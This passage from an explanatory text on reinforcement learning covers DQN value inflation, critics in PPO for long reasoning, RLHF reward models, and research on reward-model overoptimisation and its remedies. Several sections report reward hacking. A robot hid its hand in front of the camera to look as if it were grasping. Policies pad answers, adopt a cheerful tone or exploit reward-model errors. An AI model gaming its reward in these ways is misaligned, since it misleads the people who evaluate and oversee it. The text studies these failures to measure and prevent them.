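DQN meets all three conditions and still learned to play many Atari games. To find out how often such training goes wrong, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues ran 336 variants of it on 57 games. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning produced estimates above that. The estimates often passed a million before returning to a plausible size, but they did not grow without bound in any run. Taking targets from an older copy of the network made such episodes much rarer, as did waiting several steps before using a prediction. Larger networks made them more common, contrary to the researchers' expectations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the triad as a danger that DQN inherits, though these experiments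 suggest that temporary inflation is more likely than unbounded growth.

### Critics for long chains of reasoning

The critic in PPO, the algorithm that trained Stiennon and colleagues' summariser, is less prone to these problems because it doesn't choose tokens, its training target contains no maximum, and it learns from the policy's own recent outputs. But it does bootstrap, which caused trouble when developers began training language models to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

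Two papers from ByteDance in 2025 addressed this problem. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* attributes the failure to two faults in the critic. One arises because developers usually initialise the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so its score for a partial answer may not predict the final result. Suppose the copy gives 0.2 to an unfinished solution and 0.3 one token later, only because the text looks more complete. The temporal-difference error is then +0.1, and training reinforces a token that did not make a correct answer more likely. Over many such updates, the policy can stop reasoning at length.

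The other fault concerns how the final reward reaches early tokens. PPO usually computes the advantage at token t as a weighted sum of temporal-difference errors,

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …,

with λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ reduces noise by relying more on the critic's predictions. It also shrinks the weight of a reward that arrives only at the end. With λ at 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.006, and a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³. When the critic's own targets use the same sum, its early predictions have almost no direct contact with the outcome.

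The paper's method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on the initial policy's outputs before the policy starts to change. It also uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy, so the critic can learn from the undiminished final reward while the policy still benefits from lower noise. The paper reports that VC-PPO clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on tests of mathematics, programming and science, and that both changes were crucial. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built on this work with seven changes to PPO. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), one of them adjusts λ to the length of the answer.

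GRPO avoids both faults because it has no critic. Shao and colleagues left the critic out because training one is difficult and takes a lot of compute. But without a critic, GRPO doesn't assign credit to individual steps. *Reinforced MLLM* describes step-level credit as especially important in complex reasoning, where one small error can ruin everything after it.

Yue and colleagues reported that VAPO beat GRPO and DAPO, two methods without a critic, on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This suggests that a critic can be worth using in long reasoning if developers train it carefully. It isn't enough evidence to justify a general return to critics, because the main result comes from one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and one set of problems, and some of VAPO's seven changes concern exploration rather than the critic. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations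 of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, accepts the result but questions how accurately a critic can represent value in long symbolic reasoning and whether the method will generalise to unfamiliar problems.

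## Reward models trained on human comparisons, from Atari to chatbots

A program can check the answer to a competition problem against the known solution, so training on such problems doesn't need a learned reward. A good backflip or a helpful reply has no known solution to check against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used people's choices between pairs of short video clips as the training signal. Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it later became the standard way to train chatbots towards what people prefer.

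### How a choice between clips becomes a reward

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the learner plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the system occasionally shows a person two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". In the third, the reward model trains on these comparisons, which updates the rewards the learner receives.

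The reward model gives a number to every step of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the Bradley–Terry model turns them into a predicted choice:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(R₂ − R₁) ).

Only the difference between the totals matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training minimises the loss

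−μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) − μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred),

added up over all comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. After a tie, both are ½. The researchers threw away the pairs that a person couldn't compare.

In an example with invented numbers, a person compares two clips of Pong. In clip 1 the learner wins a point, and in clip 2 the ball only goes back and forth. A half-trained reward model predicts total rewards of 0.5 for clip 1 and 1.5 for clip 2, so its predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. The person picks clip 1, and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. If the totals were swapped, the loss would be 0.31. The update raises the predicted rewards along clip 1 and lowers them along clip 2, scaled by 0.73, the probability the model gave clip 2. The person doesn't say which of the 25 steps in clip 1 mattered, so the model needs many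 comparisons to single out the winning shot.

People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and stops a single mistake from dominating the training.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on the exact reward totals, probably because those totals varied so widely. In the Atari games, neither kind of training was consistently better.

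### Robots, games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, a learner trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, they used 5,500 human comparisons per game. The learner improved substantially on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the robots' reward model had two layers of 64 units.

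The researchers then tried behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, a learner trained on about 1,300 comparisons stayed level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers, who knew the system far better than an ordinary user would, made these comparisons themselves.

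Agents sometimes performed better when trained on the learned reward than on the true one. In Enduro, an agent seldom passes another car by chance, so at first the game score gives it little to learn from. The contractors who compared clips favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the score with the same family of algorithm. The contractors had been told to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. Yet their choices reflected some value (expected future reward) as well as reward, as Marklund and colleagues suppose, and in this game the mixture helped.

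It did harm in other games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave similar instructions to contractors, who preferred clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting reward trapped the learner in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, learners trained on human choices did clearly worse than learners trained on choices a program computed from the game score.

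### Collecting every comparison at the start

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one part of a system to find out what it contributed. They collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout, and the learner did poorly. Human error can't explain this, because a program made the choices and always picked the clip with more true reward. In Pong, the learner sometimes worked out how to avoid losing points but not how to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

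This may happen because the early clips come from an untrained policy that moves more or less at random, so they probably contain many missed balls, few winning shots and no long rallies. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad. As the learner improves, it reaches situations that no comparison has covered, but the reward model still assigns each one a reward. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that this reward can be too high, and that the learner then picks up wrong and often strange behaviour. In a rally, the learner can collect an inflated reward at every step while the ball stays in play.

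When people keep comparing new clips during training, they soon see the rallies beside won points and prefer the won points. In the Atari experiments, the reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones carried enough weight.

The ablation is good evidence that the learner's own progress caused the failure, because the labels were correct and the main change was when they arrived. It is also a small test, with three runs per Atari game. Ibarz and colleagues provide further evidence from frozen reward models, which had trained on 6,800 comparisons spread over the whole of an earlier learner's training. Even these models failed badly with new learners in three of nine games, and they did not do significantly better than a reward model that was still learning in any game. While comparisons kept arriving, the game score sometimes dipped as the predicted reward rose,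 but lasting exploitation appeared only after comparisons stopped.

### The hand in front of the camera

New comparisons can't correct a mistake that the human judges themselves are making. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people watching the clips took this for success, and the reward model correctly predicted their mistaken choices. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

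That repair depended on somebody noticing the trick. A person evaluating a long report or a large program may lack the time or expertise to notice one. A chatbot can also win approval by telling people what they want to hear. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed training AI assistants to help the human evaluator. Someone training a system to write fantasy novels, for example, would use other systems to summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each assistant would learn from human feedback on its own, simpler task. They left open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate from one level to the next.

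### Summaries and instructions

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had people compare whole summaries instead of clips. Each summary gets a single score rather than a reward at each step, and that score replaces the clip's total in the Bradley–Terry formula. They collected a large batch of comparisons, fitted the reward model, trained the policy against it, and could then repeat all three steps. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, as it did in the Pong ablation, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Protection against this has to come partly from the KL penalty and partly from the range of the comparisons, which covered summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines.

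Two years later, OpenAI extended the method from one task to a broad range of written instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a large language model, on prompts that users had submitted to earlier models through OpenAI's programming interface. Labellers compared the models' outputs, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the reward. The resulting models, InstructGPT, have the same architecture as GPT-3. Labellers judged that their answers were more appropriate than GPT-3's and followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably.

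A single reward model now had to score answers to very different requests. In Pong, a contractor could see the ball go past a paddle, but two answers to an open question can differ in accuracy, tone, length and caution, and the label records only which one the labeller preferred. The labellers' approval of InstructGPT shows that training moved the model towards what such labellers choose, but not whether they chose for the right reasons.

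### What else raises the score

A reward model can learn to give higher scores for any feature that tends to accompany the preferred answer in its training data. Length is the best-known example. Suppose that better answers are often longer, and that the reward model therefore adds 0.005 points per word (an invented figure). Two hundred needless words then add a full point, which raises the predicted chance of beating an equally good answer from 50% to 73%. Padding is also much easier to learn than accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues saw early signs of this in 2020, when their reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary while shortening it.

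*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) lists length bias among the commonly reported ways a policy exploits its reward model. It cites earlier work that separates the part of the reward that depends on length from the part that depends on content.

Length is only one such feature. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how 19 features affect the scores of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The model had been trained on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, in which people had chosen answers for being helpful and harmless. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to mark which features each text had, then used regression to estimate each feature's "imprint", the number of points it adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

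Harmlessness added 2.09 points to an answer's score, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the model, trained only on other data, harmlessness had lowered the score by 0.85 points, so the model did learn an intended quality from the comparisons. Eloquence, which was not one of the two goals, added 0.81 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an eloquent answer would have a 69% chance of beating a plain one that is otherwise the same. But eloquence had added 1.40 points in the earlier version, so the preference for it came from the older data and the new comparisons reduced it. Some of this preference may also be justified, since people can reasonably prefer a well-written answer.

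The finished model agreed with the human choice in 74% of the pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version. In the other 26%, it gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected, even though it had been trained on these pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with people and the finished one did not.

Labeller errors may explain some of these disagreements. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labellers on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither had. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous or noisy labels cause part of the disagreement. But two language models can share a bias, and the researchers warn that using one to check another risks circular reasoning.

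Researchers tested tone directly by having another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch from agreeing with people to disagreeing rose by 13%. The effect on any single answer is small, but a policy in training can adopt a cheerful tone in all its answers.

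### Retraining in rounds

If a policy starts to exploit length or tone, developers can collect comparisons on its latest answers and retrain the reward model. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a chatbot in 2022 because their reward model had seen too few high-scoring answers to judge them reliably. Wolf and colleagues tested how much repeated rounds of this help by running four rounds on general instructions, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions each time. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers, and its score served as the gold reward, the standard that the smaller reward models were meant to match.

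After one round, gold reward was negative for policies that had moved more than about 200 nats from their starting point. By the fourth round, with the policy restarted each time, gold reward stayed positive even at that distance. The retrained reward models matched the labeller much more closely on the answers the policies now produced.

Results were best when the reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the newest batch alone, so the number of comparisons seems to have mattered more than their spread over time. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, dropped old comparisons in their Atari experiments. But their learner began with random play, and its early clips may have been of little use for learning about competent play.

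Results also depended on which policy each round started from. The safest choice was to return to the original policy, which had only imitated good examples, and train it afresh against the new reward model. Policies carried over from the previous round kept the faults they had learned and overoptimised again in the second round. Their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then their outputs had lost much of their variety, which left training with few alternatives to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a blend of the policy's parameters from before and after the previous round's training. This gave steady improvement but did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

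For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and every design still had some overoptimisation after the fourth. Average scores also did not reflect the full problem, because in each round, once a policy had moved far enough, the spread of the reward model's scores began to diverge from the labeller's again, most rapidly in the first round.

The experiment used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million, so the gains may level off at a different point for a large chatbot. Wolf and colleagues got better results with the larger reward models. Their simulated labeller counts as correct by definition, so the experiment measures how well retraining fits a reward model to its labeller. It can't include an error like the one with the robot hand, where people would give the same wrong answer in every round and retraining would only reinforce that answer.

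## Measuring what happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

Wolf and colleagues could run four rounds of retraining because they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had made the same substitution in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to study a single round. They wanted to know how much real quality a policy gains as it trains harder against an imperfect reward model, and when that quality starts to fall. Measuring this with people is very expensive because the differences are small and each level of optimisation needs its own large batch of judgements.

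### A large reward model in place of people

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. Its score, the gold reward, was treated as correct by definition. The researchers took 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair written by a policy in response to the same prompt, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the other 90,000 to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

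Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. The policy started as a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written answers. Most runs had no KL penalty. They tracked the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. They set the starting average to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

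One of the prompts was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The researchers drew n answers and kept the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest. When n was 10, the chosen answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When n was 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on a single question fluctuate as n grows, and the trend is clear only in averages over many questions.

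The researchers could reuse the same answers for every value of n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains how to draw N answers once and rank them by proxy score, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. The answer at rank i has the highest proxy score in every group of n that contains it and n − 1 lower-ranked answers. Its weight is therefore C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b answers from a. The weighted average of the gold scores estimates the result of best-of-n.

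### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the average gold reward R:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it again.

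The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve has a slope of α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β times that distance. Its gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Since KL divergence is d², the gain reaches zero at 4 times the KL divergence at the peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

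Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 2.43. The table gives the gold reward for this and other values of n, using invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Draws, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

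With these coefficients, the curve peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 draws. Ten draws already give most of the possible gain, and the curve is so flat near the peak that stopping somewhat early or late loses little.

A curve with two adjustable coefficients can fit many datasets, so a successful prediction is better evidence than a good fit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment with 60,000. The formula predicted the new results accurately. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They settled on it after trying several others, and it can't be right near the start, where it gives an infinite slope. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

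The two methods reach the same improvement at very different KL divergences. Best-of-n selects among answers that the starting policy already writes, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO updates the policy repeatedly, and its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this movement may be unrelated to reward, for instance if the policy comes to favour one synonym over another. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at equal average reward, people rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO about the same, even though the PPO policy had moved further from its start.

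### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. β fell smoothly as parameter count grew, roughly in line with its logarithm, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β moves it a long way. With α at 0.5, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 (again, invented values) moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.55.

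More comparisons also helped, but only above a minimum of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a test loss of log 2, or 0.693, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to improve on guessing, though Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI.

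The larger policy did not overoptimise the proxy much more than the smaller one, though a more capable policy could plausibly be better at finding a proxy's errors. When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from the training because its answers were better to begin with. With only two sizes tested, these results don't establish a trend.

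Stiennon and colleagues had used a KL penalty partly to keep summaries close to the ones their reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far a policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, but training without a penalty and stopping at the same distance would have given the same gold reward, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At any given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two was larger.

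This doesn't show that KL penalties are useless in general, because the researchers had seen signs that the result was sensitive to training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

Their formula also gives an estimate of what retraining the reward model can achieve. Suppose a developer divides a distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and suppose that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round then earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds earn

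d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit of retraining is the last term, βd log k. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. Wolf and colleagues later found similarly diminishing gains. The match is only qualitative, because their best method restarted from the original policy each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds.

### Goodhart's law with and without a decline

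The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

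Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both with normal distributions and averages of zero. An answer with a high score then probably has both a high gold reward and lucky noise. If its score is c, its expected gold reward is

E(X | X + Z = c) = c · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) ).

The expected gold reward is half the score if the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, and a quarter of the score if the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward.

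When gold reward and noise each have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average proxy score of about 4.58. Half of that, 2.29, is gold reward and the other half is noise. Selecting from the same answers with a perfect evaluator would give an average gold reward of 3.24. The answer selected by the proxy is therefore much worse than its score suggests, but still much better than the average answer.

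Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, because the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy score. When n is large, the highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly √2·d standard deviations above the average. In the equal case, the proxy score therefore grows approximately as 2d and the gold reward as d, which matches the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as the regressional part of the loss.

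The measured gold reward did fall, so something else must have caused the drop. The noise may have had a different distribution, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether further optimisation is merely useless or harmful. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the relationship between score and quality no longer holds for these answers.

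Suppose, for example, that an answer L hundred words long has a quality of L − L²/10, and that no answer in the training data is longer than 100 words. Within that range, a reward model that gives each answer a score of L is never wrong by more than 0.1. A policy trained against it will write longer and longer answers. Quality peaks at 2.5 at 500 words, where the score is 5, and falls back to zero at 1,000 words, where the score is 10. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

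The reward model in this example is too simple, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They contrast it with a change of regime, in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, and no number of readings from ordinary days would reveal the fault.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional case as the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule can correct for the noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, a developer would halve every score. This removes the bias from the estimate of quality but doesn't lead to better answers, because their order stays the same. The extremal case is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases. More capacity or data can still help. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in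 β with proxy size as a gradual improvement in how well reward models score unfamiliar answers.

In causal Goodhart, the policy increases a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, for example by padding its answers. Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with its own goals. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model in this way, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

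### How much optimisation the comparisons support

A developer who has collected a certain number of comparisons needs to know how far to optimise against them. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue, the achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

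√( min( log M, K ) ).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If log M is smaller, moving further can't help because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good.

The argument uses a simplified setting with many possible answers, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is suitable. Somebody chooses M pairs of answers to compare without knowing their rewards, and the policy then picks a suitable answer.

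The limit that K sets on reward follows from a standard inequality about probability distributions. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so it earns the average reward. A policy within K nats of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 over that average, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The policy has no information about any other answers, so their expected value is the average. At best, it can find the top answer among those 2pM, for a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). If every answer suits every prompt (p = 1), this limit is 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much data.

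Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, using all M comparisons to rank them completely. For each prompt, the policy draws at random about e^K of the ranked answers that suit it and picks the highest ranked. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the gain is still within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when both limits are large. Random errors in the labels reduce the guaranteed gain but don't change the form of the law.

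The researchers tested the part of the law that concerns data with a larger version of the 2022 design. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A separate 4-billion-parameter model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers paired these answers to make up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved at any n.

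For ten proxies of 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With larger proxies, √(log M) accounted for between 97.0% and 98.9%. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, it accounted for between 94.7% and 96.3% for the two smaller sizes.

These results make it very unlikely that gold reward keeps growing in proportion to the number of comparisons, M, or to its square root. They are weaker evidence that it follows √(log M) exactly. With noise-free labels, √(log M) had a statistically significant advantage over log M for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers also added data by adding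 prompts, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

The agreement is still encouraging because the real gold rewards did not match the theory's assumption. For four prompts the researchers examined, the distributions were skewed towards low scores. The result also held when they replaced best-of-n with a weighted choice in which an answer's probability grew exponentially with its proxy score. This weighted choice approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the researchers did not train any policies.

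The theory explains why gold reward stops rising but not why it then falls. Its proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising harder can't lower the expected gold reward, and the curve levels off. With real reward models, the fall comes from their confident errors about unfamiliar answers.

### Choosing where to stop

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). Multiplying the number of comparisons, M, by a thousand then justifies raising K by only 6.9 nats. The rule doesn't say where to stop, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. Even with p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, their two bounds leave open whether raising K stops helping at 6.7 nats or at 13.3. For best-of-n, those values correspond to about 2,000 and 1.6 million draws.

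A developer also can't transfer a limit from best-of-n to PPO, because PPO needs more divergence for the same improvement. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, its reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats of divergence before true quality began to fall. The proxy score keeps rising past this point, so it can't be used to detect the decline. The developer has to check the policy's latest answers against a better standard during training, and return to an earlier version if quality has dropped.

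These experiments, like that of Wolf and colleagues, used another reward model as the better standard. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In the riddle about holes, for example, the highest-scoring of 30,000 answers described a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the pothole answer counts as an improvement in the averages.

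The random label errors that Aouad and colleagues added don't reproduce this problem either, because random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, while a preference that labellers share, such as one for confident wording, does not. The gold model and the proxies in the 2022 experiment were also all versions of GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlation between reward models could mean their results don't apply to people.

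Experiments with human judges confirm that the choice of proxy affects how soon quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws and had people judge the selected summaries. Selecting by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, gave much worse summaries than selecting by their reward models, and quality fell much sooner. But they did not establish general values of α and β for human judgement. If a policy learns to exploit the labellers' mistakes as well as the reward model's, the quality that people care about could start to fall before any gold model's score does.

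## Ensembles, divergence penalties and updated reward models as remedies

A developer who stops training early avoids the decline in quality but gives up any further improvement. Other remedies are meant to make longer training safe, either by changing how the evaluator scores answers or by limiting how far the policy can move from its starting point.

### Scoring with several reward models

If one reward model overrates a bad answer, others trained separately may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k from an ensemble of k reward models:

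mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k,

worst case = the smallest of R₁, …, R_k,

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ · (variance of R₁, …, R_k).

Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, just as TD3 uses the lower estimate from its two critics. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the reward models, scaled by λ. The table uses invented scores to compare a sound answer with a flawed one that one reward model overrates.

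| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Flawed | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

The mean favours the flawed answer because one large error outweighs four accurate scores. The other two methods favour the sound answer.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Because human labellers often disagree, the researchers also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed.

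In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Gold reward never declined under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scoring, but it did under mean scoring when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it was trained with uncertainty-weighted scoring. The policy trained on the mean was probably moving towards answers that only some members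 overrated, which may be why caution helped.

Fine-tuning five copies of a small model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one, and ensembles of four did almost as well as ensembles of five. But the labels were reversed at random, whereas people's labeling mistakes often follow a pattern.

### Errors that all members share

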